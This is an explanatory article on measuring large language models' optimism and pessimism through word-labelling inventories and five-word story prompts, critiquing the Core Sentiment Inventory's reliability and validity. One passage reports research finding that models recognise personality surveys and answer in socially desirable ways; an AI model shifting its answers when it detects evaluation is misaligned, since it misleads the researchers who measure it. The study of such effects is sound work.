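# Measuring Sentiment Tendencies of Large Language Models Through Constrained Creative Writing

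## What is being measured, and why researchers ask for stories

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people use them for nearly every sort of writing, including fiction. Some researchers have tried to measure the tone of that fiction. They give a model five words and ask for a story, which a reader or another program then scores for how sad or cheerful it is. The researchers combine a few hundred of these scores to estimate whether the model's stories tend towards optimism or pessimism.

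*Beyond BFI* (Ma, Gong and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea furthest. Its Core Sentiment Inventory (CSI) has a model label 5,000 common words per language, in English and Chinese, as "comedy" or "tragedy". To check whether those labels predict anything, the researchers have the model write stories, which a second language model scores out of 10 for tragedy and comedy. Two of the published stories are by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Asked to use the words Africa, Show, home, exceptions and hits, GPT-4o wrote about a village festival with animal masks and drumming, which scored 1 for tragedy and 8 for comedy. Given the words tears, warning, adult, beliefs and spirits, it wrote about weeping ghosts bound to a forest, which scored 6 for tragedy and 2 for comedy.

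A model's own sentiment tendency is hard to measure because the required words also affect the story. Almost anyone who had to fit "tears" and "warning" into a story would write something gloomier than a story about a festival. The model's own tendency, if it has one, must be separate from the effect of the words.

Ma, Gong and colleagues (2024) changed their term for what the test measures. The September 2024 abstract of *Leveraging Implicit Sentiments* used "sentiment tendencies", while the later version refers to personality traits. The earlier term is more modest and probably easier to defend.

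### Some vocabulary

A language model continues a prompt, the text a person gives it, one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step it computes a score *z* for every candidate, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one candidate and adds it to the text. The sampling temperature *T* controls how random the draw is, because the probability of candidate *i* is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). Suppose the only candidates for the next word are "laughed" and "wept", with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 94 and 6 per cent, and at 0 the model always picks "laughed". A low temperature can therefore make a slight preference look like a fixed habit. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024) used 0.7 to collect stories, while Ma and colleagues set 0 as their default to make outputs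 reproducible.

Developers train these models in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. A base model asked for a story may well respond with a list of further writing exercises, because a page that contains one exercise could plausibly continue with more. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant, usually through a mix of methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers and makes the one preferred by people or another model more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure assigns each a reward, and training makes answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely. The tone of a model's fiction could come from either stage.

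Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a word, sentence or whole text is. "Rainbow" has positive valence and "grief" has negative valence. A model's disposition is a stable tendency that appears across many prompts and isn't determined by any one of them. A single sad story about ghosts has a valence, but identifying a disposition requires many stories written from varied prompts.

### The trouble with questionnaires

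The obvious way to learn about a personality is to ask, and psychologists have a standard questionnaire for this, the Big Five Inventory (BFI), in which a person rates 44 statements from 1 to 5. According to *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023), averaging the ratings gives a score for each of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, proneness to distress). *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) lists the statements given to models, including "I see myself as someone who is talkative" and "I see myself as someone who is depressed, blue". The usual prompt, reproduced in *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025), allows only a number as a reply, with 3 meaning "neither agree nor disagree".

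Models often avoid taking a position. Some reply that, as AI language models, they have no personal opinions, and others choose the middle of the scale. Ma and colleagues gave the inventory repeatedly to six models and found that one version of GPT-4 was non-committal on 82 per cent of the statements and another on 48 per cent. Meta's Llama 3.1 was non-committal on only 6 per cent, but it gave the same answer each time on just 23 of the 44 statements, as did GPT-4o.

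Ma and colleagues count neutral answers as a sign of unreliability, which seems a little harsh. "Neither agree nor disagree" may be the most accurate answer available to a program when asked whether it is talkative. Still, a questionnaire cannot distinguish between models if most of them give a string of neutral answers. GPT-4o repeated its earlier answer on 75 per cent of the English CSI words and 52 per cent of the BFI statements, but some of that gap may come from the number of options. The CSI offers essentially two answers and the BFI five, so random answers would match half the time on the CSI and a fifth of the time on the BFI.

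A more damaging problem is that the scores change with details of the prompt that should not affect them. Ma and colleagues found that BFI results shifted substantially when they changed only the number of questions in a prompt, or whether it included the earlier conversation. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, had measured the effect of question count using a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. When they raised the number of questions per prompt from 1 to 20, GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 and its extraversion score rose from 3.00 to 3.74. Across the five traits, the average shift was 1.2 standard deviations of human scores, which is very large for a change in layout.

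They argue that models recognise when they are taking a personality test and then give the answers people generally admire. Given five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey, with one question in the prompt, had about the same effect as asking five questions together. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature did not remove the bias. Rewording every item to mean the reverse roughly halved it, so a tendency to agree cannot fully explain it.

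This complicates measuring optimism, because low neuroticism and high extraversion are the cheerful ends of their scales. The same model would look more cheerful when given twenty questions at once than when given one. The models in that experiment are now old, but researchers are still working on the problem. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) has the model choose between statements about different traits that are about equally flattering, so that neither answer makes it look better.

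### A test built on reaction times

Psychologists had faced the same obstacle when studying people. *Implicit Social Cognition* (2022) reports that openly negative statements about race and gender began to fade from surveys around the middle of the twentieth century, and that social psychologists came to doubt whether self-reports were valid where social norms influenced the answers, so they looked for indirect methods. In an earlier work of the same title, Greenwald and Banaji (1995) theorized that past experience influences people's judgements in ways that they cannot discover by introspection.

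*Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the Implicit Association Test, which grew out of this theory. A participant uses two keyboard keys to sort names of flowers from names of insects, then pleasant words from unpleasant ones. Next the two tasks alternate on the same keys, with flowers and pleasant words on one key and insects and unpleasant words on the other. Finally flowers and insects swap keys, so that "wasp" shares a key with "happy", and most people slow down. In a test of 32 students, responses were slower by about 167 milliseconds on average. A parallel version with musical instruments and weapons gave a difference of about 186 milliseconds.

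Every item in this procedure has a right answer. A rose, for example, is a flower. Participants are never asked what they think of roses or wasps, so the evidence comes entirely from how quickly they respond. Lane, Banaji and colleagues, in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, trace this use of timing to the nineteenth-century physiologist F. C. Donders. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, overhauled the scoring but still based it mainly on speed. They scaled each person's time difference by how variable that person's responses were and added a penalty for errors.

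Ma and colleagues base the CSI's labelling step on this test. Their prompt gives the model a batch of words and asks whether each one makes it think more of comedy or of tragedy, with the instruction "Quick reaction: Don't overthink it". They don't record response times, which would be hard to interpret anyway. A model that answers without writing out its reasoning does about the same amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so telling it to hurry doesn't make it faster.

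The human test loses quite a lot when it is adapted without response times. There are no competing key assignments to interfere with a response, so there is no slowing to measure. A single label also doesn't show how strong an association is, so a word the model only just puts under "tragedy" looks the same as one that could hardly go anywhere else. And the model states its association when asked, which is the kind of direct answer the human test was designed to avoid. The result is closer to a word-association questionnaire, though it still has the real advantage of not asking the model about itself. The version of GPT-4 that was non-committal on 82 per cent of the BFI was non-committal on 0.25 per cent of the English CSI.

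Some of the lost strength may be recoverable from the model's probabilities. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) scores models on an inventory of everyday situations by treating the most probable of six replies, after adjusting for length, as the model's choice. Researchers could similarly grade each CSI word by the probability of "comedy" relative to "tragedy".

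### Stories from cue words

Creativity researchers also use a similar story task with people. In *Divergent semantic integration (DSI)*, Johnson, Kaufman and colleagues (2022) had raters score the creativity of short narratives that people wrote from prompts such as the words stamp, letter and send. These words are closely related, so they easily suggest a dull story in which somebody posts a letter. Johnson and colleagues contrast a story about a letter to a grandmother about the grandchildren with one in which a grandmother sends a digital letter to an alien species to keep a war from restarting. Their automatic score averages the distance in meaning between all the words of a story, and accounted for up to 72 per cent of the variation in human creativity ratings. *Creativity supports learning through associative thinking* used the task more recently, giving participants five minutes to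 write roughly five sentences.

None of that concerns mood. Ma and colleagues keep the basic task, in which the model must include a few given words but is otherwise unconstrained, and use it to measure mood instead. They require five words, don't ask for creativity, and have the resulting stories scored for tragedy and comedy.

Story requests appeal to researchers because they are an ordinary thing to ask of a chatbot and there is no "correct" personality to display. The response also shows the model's behaviour, whereas a questionnaire yields only a self-description. Researchers can vary the compulsory words in steps, from five "comedy" words to five "tragedy" words. The drawback is that a story is about someone other than the model.

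### What optimism means in people

*Optimism Versus Pessimism as Predictors of Physical Health* (Scheier, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) defines optimism as a generalised expectation that favourable outcomes will occur, and pessimism as the expectation of unfavourable ones. Psychologists usually call this kind of optimism dispositional optimism. Carver and Scheier add that optimists expect good things to happen to them personally, and that this expectation covers their whole life, not only their work or health.

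The standard questionnaire follows this definition closely. The University of Miami's *LOT-R (Life Orientation Test-Revised)* page lists all ten statements. Three are hopeful ("In uncertain times, I usually expect the best"), three are gloomy ("If something can go wrong for me, it will"), and four are fillers. The six hopeful and gloomy statements are about the respondent's own expectations, which may not match the mood of the stories that person writes.

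Psychologists disagree about whether optimism and pessimism are opposite ends of a single scale. They usually treat them that way, reversing the scores on the pessimistic items and adding them to the optimistic ones. But several statistical analyses have found that the two kinds of item form separate clusters, and a person can be neither an optimist nor a pessimist. Scheier and colleagues reanalysed 61 samples with more than 221,000 people and found that good physical health was more strongly associated with the absence of pessimism than with the presence of optimism, though both links were tiny. The CSI also scores optimism and pessimism separately, but its scores are based on counts of word labels, and it has no item about what the model expects to happen.

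### Correlation, reliability and validity

Arguments about tests like these lean on three ideas from statistics and psychometrics. The correlation coefficient *r* expresses how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, from −1 (one falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 to 1. For paired values *x* and *y*, with means x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Suppose three hypothetical stories have 0, 2 and 4 tragic words in their prompts and tragedy scores of 2, 3 and 7. In the formula for *r*, the numerator is 10 and the denominator is about 10.6, so *r* is 0.94. If the scores were 2.0, 2.1 and 2.5 instead, *r* would still be 0.94, although hardly any reader would notice the difference between the stories. A high *r* can therefore occur with a very small effect. The value of *r* also depends on the sample. Greenwald and colleagues point out that height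 and weight may correlate almost perfectly in newborn babies and much less in professional football players, whose girths vary more.

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. One way to check it is to give people the same test twice. *Loneliness and Optimism among Polish Nursing Students during the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites correlations between first and second scores on the optimism questionnaire for four groups of students, who retook it after 4 to 28 months. The correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the students' rankings within each group stayed roughly the same, with some drift.

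Validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and a test can be reliable without being valid. GPT-4's questionnaire answers are an example. Salecha and colleagues found that the answers were highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha (a standard index of agreement among a test's items) above 0.93, where 0.7 counts as adequate. Yet the scores shifted by more than a standard deviation depending on how many questions were presented together.

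Evidence that a test is valid has to come from outside the test. The inventory in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* measures negative beliefs about oneself, and 515 adults completed a short form of it. Those who chose more negative replies also tended to report lower self-esteem (*r* = −0.56), more loneliness (0.49) and more symptoms of depression (0.51), as one would expect if the inventory works. Such comparisons can be hard to interpret. The Implicit Association Test's correlations with people's stated attitudes range from 0.11 (attitudes to age) to 0.69 (preferences between presidential candidates). A sceptic can take the low correlations as a failure of the test, but its designers expected the two kinds of measure to diverge.

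There is no accepted measure of a language model's optimism to compare against. Ma and colleagues use the tone of the stories as outside evidence and report correlations above 0.85.

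## How the words are chosen and sorted into comic and tragic

Ma and colleagues wanted words that were not obviously comic or tragic, so they kept nouns and verbs and left out adjectives and adverbs, which earlier research had found to carry most of the sentiment in a text. Presumably every model would put "joyful" under comedy and "dreadful" under tragedy, and words that all models sort the same way can't be used to distinguish between them.

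They also wanted common words, so they ran a part-of-speech tagger, which marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on, over 17 public datasets of chatbot conversations and of instructions with example answers. They counted the nouns and verbs and took 5,000 frequent ones in each language, so the Chinese inventory is not a translation of the English one.

The vocabulary is typical of chatbots, with "AI", "individuals" and "practices" among the 100 most frequent English entries. Less frequent entries include "hygiene", "motor", "wagging" and "Zealand". A few, such as "s" and "h", look like fragments left over from processing. The inventory also lists "it" and "It" separately, as well as "is", "was", "were" and "been", so it holds rather fewer than 5,000 different words. Every entry counts equally in the scores, however rare it is.

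Some emotional words remain on the lists even without the adjectives. The English list has "bullying", "heal" and "tears", and the Chinese list has the words for "disease" and "pollution". These probably have little effect on comparisons between models, since most models will label them the same way, but they do raise every model's pessimism score.

### Collecting the labels

In each run, the researchers give the model 30 words per prompt, so a whole inventory takes about 167 prompts. The model writes "comedy" or "tragedy" next to each word, though it occasionally writes "neutral" or "unrelated" instead. The researchers then reshuffle the words and repeat the run, with the temperature at 0 both times.

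*Measuring Sentiment Tendencies of Large Language Models Through Constrained Creative Writing* adapts a word association test for social stereotypes. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave models a shuffled list of, say, seven wedding words and seven office words, and had them write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is the share of Julia's words that are wedding words, plus the share of Ben's words that are office words, minus 1. Perfectly stereotyped answers score 1, and answers with no stereotype score 0.

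That score compares two groups of words, so a general lean towards one answer cancels out. Suppose a model writes "Julia" after six of the seven wedding words and six of the seven office words. It leans strongly towards "Julia", but its score is 6/12 + 1/2 − 1 = 0. The CSI has no comparison group, so if a model tends to write "comedy" whenever a word suggests nothing in particular, this raises its optimism score.

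Bai and colleagues also used several wordings of the prompt and randomised which of the two names came first. The published CSI prompt has one wording in each language and always puts comedy before tragedy. Order can strongly affect some models' choices. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two baby names, two numbers or two fictional cities, showing each pair in both orders and under 50 paraphrases of the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first baby name 82 per cent of the time, while GPT-5 Mini did so 51 per cent of the time. With cities, GPT-5 Mini picked the first option 39 per cent of the time. Putting comedy first could therefore raise a model's optimism score, lower it or have no effect. Swapping the order in half of the prompts would have been an easy way to check.

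### Three scores from two runs

For an inventory of *n* words, let *C* be the number that the model labels "comedy" in every run, and *T* the number that it labels "tragedy" in every run. The scores are

optimism = *C* / *n*

pessimism = *T* / *n*

neutrality = (*n* − *C* − *T*) / *n*

Neutrality takes in everything left over, so the three always add up to 1.

In an invented example, a model sorts an inventory of ten words twice. Both times it puts picnic, neighbour, harvest, letter and engine under comedy, and delay and border under tragedy. It puts window under comedy the first time and tragedy the second, and does the reverse with winter. It answers "neutral" for invoice both times. Window, winter and invoice all count as neutral, so optimism is 5/10, or 0.5, pessimism is 0.2 and neutrality is 0.3.

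The consistency rate is 0.8, because eight of the ten words, including invoice, got the same answer twice. Ma and colleagues also report a reluctancy rate, the share of answers that are non-committal, which here is 2 out of 20, or 0.1. Neutrality (0.3) is slightly higher than one minus consistency (0.2) because one word stayed neutral.

The number of runs also affects the scores. If a model labels a word as though tossing a coin, the chance that the word gets the same label every time is one in two over two runs, but only one in sixteen over five. More runs would move such words from optimism and pessimism to neutrality without any change in the model.

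### What six models scored

Ma and colleagues report scores for six models from 2023 and 2024. These models are now old, so the scores are best treated as a historical record.

| Model | Language | Optimism | Pessimism | Neutrality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | English | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | Chinese | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4 (1106) | English | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
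| GPT-4 (1106) | Chinese | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 (0125) | English | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 (0125) | Chinese | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | English | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Chinese | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2-72B | English | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2-72B | Chinese | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | English | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
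| Llama-3.1-70B | Chinese | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

In English, optimism scores range from 0.45 for Llama to 0.73 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and every model put more words firmly under comedy than under tragedy. In Chinese, only Llama favored tragedy, with pessimism at 0.48 and optimism at 0.28. Ma and colleagues don't explain why. A gloomier Chinese word list can't be the whole reason, because both versions of GPT-4 scored higher on optimism in Chinese than in English.

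Comparing one model's scores across languages is unreliable because both the words and the language of the instructions differ. Ma and colleagues tested the effect of the instructions with Qwen2, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When they gave it the English words with Chinese instructions, its optimism score fell from 0.60 to 0.52, a drop slightly larger than the gap between its ordinary English and Chinese scores.

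### Which words went where

For each model, Ma and colleagues list the 20 most frequent words in each category. GPT-4o's English lists are odd, with "help", "health" and "energy" under comedy and "time", "work", "world" and "research" under tragedy. Many entries are small grammatical words, and these show a pattern.

| Word | Comedy in both runs | Neutral or changed | Tragedy in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
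| to be | is | be | was, were, been, being |
| to have | has | have | had |
| to use | using | use, Use | used |
| they | they | They | them |

GPT-4o mostly put present forms under comedy and past forms under tragedy. Qwen2 put "was", "had" and "were" under comedy, which counts against a general explanation such as that accounts of loss tend to be in the past tense. Capitalization can also make a difference. For GPT-4o, "they" was comic and "They" was unsettled, while for GPT-4 (1106) it was the reverse.

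Ma and colleagues treat each label as the model's stance towards the word. They warn that negative labels for "work", "government" and "healthcare" may point to unintended biases, which could do harm when people use the models in those areas. But one label is weak evidence of a bias. GPT-4o gave "had" the same label as "work", in the same way, and it's hard to see what a negative stance towards "had" would be.

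*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) interprets a similar test more cautiously. In that test, 24 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, sorted positive and negative words into "self-interest" and "other-interest". The paper advises treating the scores as "explicit semantic associations rather than unconscious implicit attitudes". On that reading, a CSI label records what a word tends to appear with in text.

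*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) provides some direct evidence for this. The study used neutral words that usually appear near pleasant or unpleasant ones. For example, "restore" tends to come before words like "peace" and "health", and "cause" before words like "damage" and "illness". Apsel and Jones gave GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 lists of strongly pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to match each one with a neutral word of either kind. Across 200 runs, the models tended to match pleasant words with words like "restore" and unpleasant words with words like "cause". When the models rated the neutral words directly, the ratings of the two kinds did not differ significantly, although with four words of each kind only a large difference would have been significant.

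So a plain word may land under tragedy because of the sentences it usually appears in. Apsel and Jones note that many psychologists now explain people's results on the Implicit Association Test in a similar way, as a product of which things people have repeatedly encountered together. This doesn't explain every label, though. Apsel and Jones class "provide" as a word that usually appears in positive contexts, but GPT-4o put it under tragedy.

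### How reliable the labels are

Ma and colleagues claim that the CSI is up to 45 per cent more consistent than the Big Five Inventory. That figure matches Llama's results, where the consistency rate was 0.76 on the English CSI and 0.52 on the questionnaire. But the CSI has fewer answer options, so more of its agreement is luck. A standard correction subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that could remain:

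corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

With chance at 0.5 for the CSI and 0.2 for the questionnaire, Llama's figures become 0.51 and 0.40, and the CSI's advantage shrinks from 45 per cent to about 27 per cent. GPT-4o's figures are almost the same. GPT-4 (0125) has nearly equal figures on the two tests, 0.67 and 0.66, while GPT-4 (1106) does clearly better on the questionnaire, at 0.72 against 0.48. The CSI figure is still higher for four of the six models.

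Those chance levels assume that a guessing model uses all the options equally, but real models favour some over others. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "comedy" for about 80 per cent of the English words. Two sets of random labels with that split would agree 68 per cent of the time, and allowing for this lowers the model's corrected agreement from 0.72 to 0.56. The questionnaire has the same problem, sometimes more severely. GPT-4 (0125) was non-committal on 82 per cent of the statements, so giving the same answer twice to 73 per cent of them is barely better than chance.

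The comparison also puts the questionnaire at a disadvantage because consistency means an exact match, so a change from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as much as a change from one end of the scale to the other. And with only 44 statements, one changed answer moves the questionnaire's consistency rate by more than two percentage points.

Consistency also largely determines the neutrality score. In the table of six models, neutrality is almost exactly one minus the consistency rate. The biggest difference is one percentage point, for GPT-4 (1106) in English, and GPT-3.5 Turbo has none. Hardly any words stayed neutral in both runs. A model with high neutrality on this test changed many of its labels, which is not what most people would call a neutral temperament.

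Labels can change even at temperature 0, probably mainly because the words are reshuffled. The second time, each word appears among 29 different neighbours, which are part of the text the model bases its answer on. But even an identical prompt can get a different answer. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a company's servers process many people's requests together, and the size of the group can slightly alter the arithmetic. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), such variation hardly affects probabilities close to 0 or 1 but is significant between 0.2 and 0.8. At temperature 0, it would matter mainly for words that the model is almost equally likely to label comic or tragic.

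Some of the labels that did not change must also be due to chance. Suppose GPT-4o had firm labels for some English words and labelled the rest at random. About half of the randomly labelled words would match across two runs. Since 25 per cent of the labels changed, another 25 per cent would have matched by chance, leaving only half the words with firm labels. Roughly 35 per cent of all the words would be firmly comic and 15 per cent firmly tragic, compared with published scores of 48 and 27. Words surely don't divide so neatly into firm and random, but two runs are too few to tell which labels are firm.

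### What happens when the settings change

Ma and colleagues reran the test on GPT-4o, Qwen2 and Llama with different temperatures and batch sizes. With an inventory of 5,000 words, ordinary sampling error is around 0.007 for a score near 0.5. Several of the shifts they found are more than ten times that size.

GPT-4o's optimism rose from 0.48 to 0.57 when the temperature went from 0 to 0.1, and its consistency rose from 0.75 to 0.85. A higher temperature ought to make answers less repeatable, but GPT-4o was more consistent even at temperature 1 than at 0. The run at temperature 0 with batches of 30 also had lower optimism and consistency than the runs with other batch sizes, and 4 per cent of its answers were non-committal, compared with less than half of one per cent for every other batch size.

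That run looks like a fluke, possibly caused by GPT-4o answering "neutral" to a few whole batches. GPT-4o's scores in the main English results come from the same run, so if it is a fluke, the published figures understate how optimistic and consistent GPT-4o was on this test. The same change in temperature made almost no difference to Qwen2 or Llama, though Llama's optimism drifted down from 0.45 to 0.39 as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.

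Batch size has a more regular effect. All three models were more optimistic and less pessimistic with 100 words in a prompt than with 10. Llama's optimism rose from 0.42 to 0.49 and its pessimism fell from 0.36 to 0.25, widening the gap between them from 0.06 to 0.25. Ma and colleagues criticise the Big Five Inventory because its results shift with the number of questions in a prompt, but their own test has a milder form of the same weakness.

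The paper acknowledges that absolute scores can shift with the settings but says the profiles stay robust and comparable across conditions. This is a fair description of the results for batch size and temperature. Qwen2 was the most optimistic of the three models and Llama the least at every batch size and temperature tested.

The ranking changes when the answer words change. Ma and colleagues also tried the pairs "good" and "bad", and "enjoyable" and "unpleasant". Each cell below lists optimism first, then pessimism.

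| Answer words | GPT-4o | Qwen2-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| comedy / tragedy | 0.48, 0.27 | 0.60, 0.23 | 0.45, 0.31 |
| good / bad | 0.43, 0.09 | 0.64, 0.15 | 0.74, 0.18 |
| enjoyable / unpleasant | 0.44, 0.20 | 0.55, 0.31 | 0.54, 0.31 |

Llama is the least optimistic of the three models with "comedy" and "tragedy", but the most optimistic, by a clear margin, with "good" and "bad". GPT-4o's pessimism falls from 0.27 to 0.09 with the new words, mostly because it gave more non-committal replies (37 per cent). Neutrality also has a different meaning here, since about 27 per cent of the words were neutral for GPT-4o in both runs, whereas almost none were with "comedy" and "tragedy".

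Ma and colleagues chose "comedy" and "tragedy" because models rarely refuse to use them. That is a sensible practical reason, but it doesn't show that this pair measures optimism best. By their own standards, "good" and "bad" would suit Llama better, since its consistency rate with that pair was 0.92 and it rarely refused to answer.

The pairs may measure different things. A comedy can be a story that ends well or a story that is funny, and funny words are not always pleasant. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) describes ratings by 821 people of how humorous nearly 5,000 words are, and reports that humour was only weakly related to valence. Some of what the CSI counts as optimism could instead reflect which words a model associates with humour.

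### Related tests on newer models

No one seems to have published CSI results for models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers still use the kind of test the CSI came from, with more checks. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) applies the word association test of Bai and colleagues to a Dutch street language, using GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and others. The researchers did pilot studies on temperature and prompt structure, then used three wordings of the prompt and ran each prompt five times. They also dropped street-language words that the models could not paraphrase.

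Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could change the labels. Apsel and Jones compared models with and without this step. Reasoning cut Claude's average score on social stereotypes from 0.59 to 0.18 and the GPT models' from 0.41 to 0.13, but made no significant difference on neutral words like "cause" and "restore". Most CSI words are closer to "cause" than to a social stereotype, so reasoning models might well label them much as earlier models did.

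Kriegmair and Wulff come nearest to a modern version of the CSI's inventory. They had ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download), including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, rate words on 14 qualities. For valence, each model gave some 107,000 words one rating for how positive they were and another for how negative, five times over at temperature 1. The researchers then split every rating into parts:

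rating = overall average + the word's shared value + the model's general lean + the model's own view of that word + noise

The models largely agreed about which words are pleasant. Differences between models in how they rated particular words accounted for 4.8 per cent of the variation in valence ratings, the lowest figure of the 14 qualities, compared with 34 per cent for ratings of how masculine or feminine a word was. The CSI might find larger differences between models, because it leaves out many of the plainly pleasant and unpleasant words and allows no answer in between.

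An optimism score averages over thousands of words, so a model's views of particular words mostly cancel out. When models label the same list, most of the difference between their scores must therefore come from their general lean. A real tendency to see things in a good light would raise the score, but so would a habit of writing "comedy" when in doubt, and the score can't separate the two. Kriegmair and Wulff regard the general lean as response bias and look for a model's individuality in its views of particular words. They leave open whether those views predict what a model does in other tasks.

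## How a word list is turned into a story task

Ma and colleagues use the labels from the association test to build writing prompts. Each prompt lists five seed words that the model must use in a story. The lists come in six mixes, ranging from five words that the model put under comedy to five that it put under tragedy. The researchers drew 100 lists at random for each mix, so every model wrote 600 stories. The English prompt is "Please write a story using the following words", followed by the list. It doesn't specify a mood, genre, audience or length.

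Every seed word is either comic or tragic, so the words whose labels changed between runs presumably never appear in a prompt. For GPT-4o, this excludes about a quarter of the English inventory, probably the words that lean least in either direction. Each list has five words, so none can be split evenly between comic and tragic. Ma and colleagues also did not include a prompt with no required words, which would have been the most direct way to see what tone a model chooses by default.

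Each model seems to get its own lists, based on its own labels, so "had" could be a tragic seed word for GPT-4o and a comic one for Qwen2. This makes sense if the aim is to test whether a model's labels predict its own stories, but it makes the stories of different models hard to compare, because two models given five "tragic" words each may have quite different words.

The 600 lists have room for 1,500 comic words and 1,500 tragic ones. GPT-4o had 2,396 firmly comic English words and 1,363 firmly tragic ones, so a typical word turns up about once or not at all. The task can show whether stories get sadder as the number of tragic words rises, but very little about any single word. It would take dozens of stories, from lists that all include "government" but otherwise vary, to find out whether a model that puts the word under tragedy also writes negatively about government.

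### How much room a word leaves

GPT-4o's festival story, written from the words "Africa", "Show", "home", "exceptions" and "hits", shows how many decisions the prompt leaves to the model. The "hits" are drumbeats, but chart songs, punches or missile strikes would have satisfied the prompt equally well. For "exceptions", Kofi becomes an exception to the village's norms and young and old embrace him, though a darker story could have had the village drive him out.

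If a model has a tendency of its own, it should show up in decisions like these. Some words leave the writer less choice than others. "Tears" suggests sadness, though a writer could make them tears of laughter. Words like "is" and "was" barely constrain the story, because nearly every story contains them anyway. Few of the 5,000 words are like this, but a list that includes one effectively has only four seed words.

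The decisions also affect one another. Once GPT-4o had chosen a village festival, the hits were much more likely to come from a drum than a missile. So a model may set the tone with the first word or two it builds on and fit in the rest afterwards. Researchers could test this by changing the order of the five words.

### Sixty models and sixty people

Creativity researchers use a similar task with a shorter word list and more instructions. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, researchers asked 60 people and 60 models for a creative story of at most five sentences. The people were fluent English speakers living in the UK. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, ranged from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to small open-weight models.

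Everyone wrote from the same four sets of three words. Two sets had words close in meaning (stamp, letter, send; petrol, diesel, pump) and two had words far apart in meaning (gloom, payment, exist; organ, empire, comply). The prompt ruled out the most obvious plot, such as stamping a letter and sending it. The researchers dropped stories shorter than three sentences or longer than seven, which left 431.

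They measured diversity in two ways: by how rarely a story repeats its own phrases, and by how far its meaning is from that of the other stories written from the same words. Their measures of novelty and surprise both use *D*, the average distance in meaning between the main words of a text. For a story of *F* sentences,

novelty = 2 × |*D*(story) − *D*(all stories)|

surprise = 2/(*F* − 1) × Σ |*D*(sentence *i*) − *D*(sentence *i* − 1)|

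where the sum runs from the second sentence to the last. The novelty formula has a quirk. It takes the absolute difference, so a story whose words are unusually close in meaning counts as novel too. That may be why the closely related cue words produced higher novelty scores than the distant ones, which is the reverse of what one might expect.

The human stories were more diverse, novel and surprising. The models wrote longer stories with more complicated sentences. People wrote more varied stories from distant cue words than from close ones, but the distance made no significant difference to the variety of the models' stories.

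The models also relied on stock phrases. "In the heart of the" appeared 33 times in their stories, while the most common five-word phrases in the human stories appeared only twice. GPT-4o's festival story for the CSI opens similarly, with "in the heart of Africa". Each model wrote only one story per word set, so different models must have come up with the same phrase independently. A study that only compares models with each other would miss any habitual tone they share. The CSI story task has no human comparison group, which would help reveal such a tone.

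Three groups of judges then rated the stories for creativity on a five-point scale and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one. The first group was two experts, both psychology graduate students with experience of creative writing. The second was 96 people without such training, who rated 273 of the stories. The third was Claude, Gemini and GPT-4, which rated all the stories.

| Judges | Creativity of human stories | Creativity of model stories | Correct guesses about the writer |
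|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
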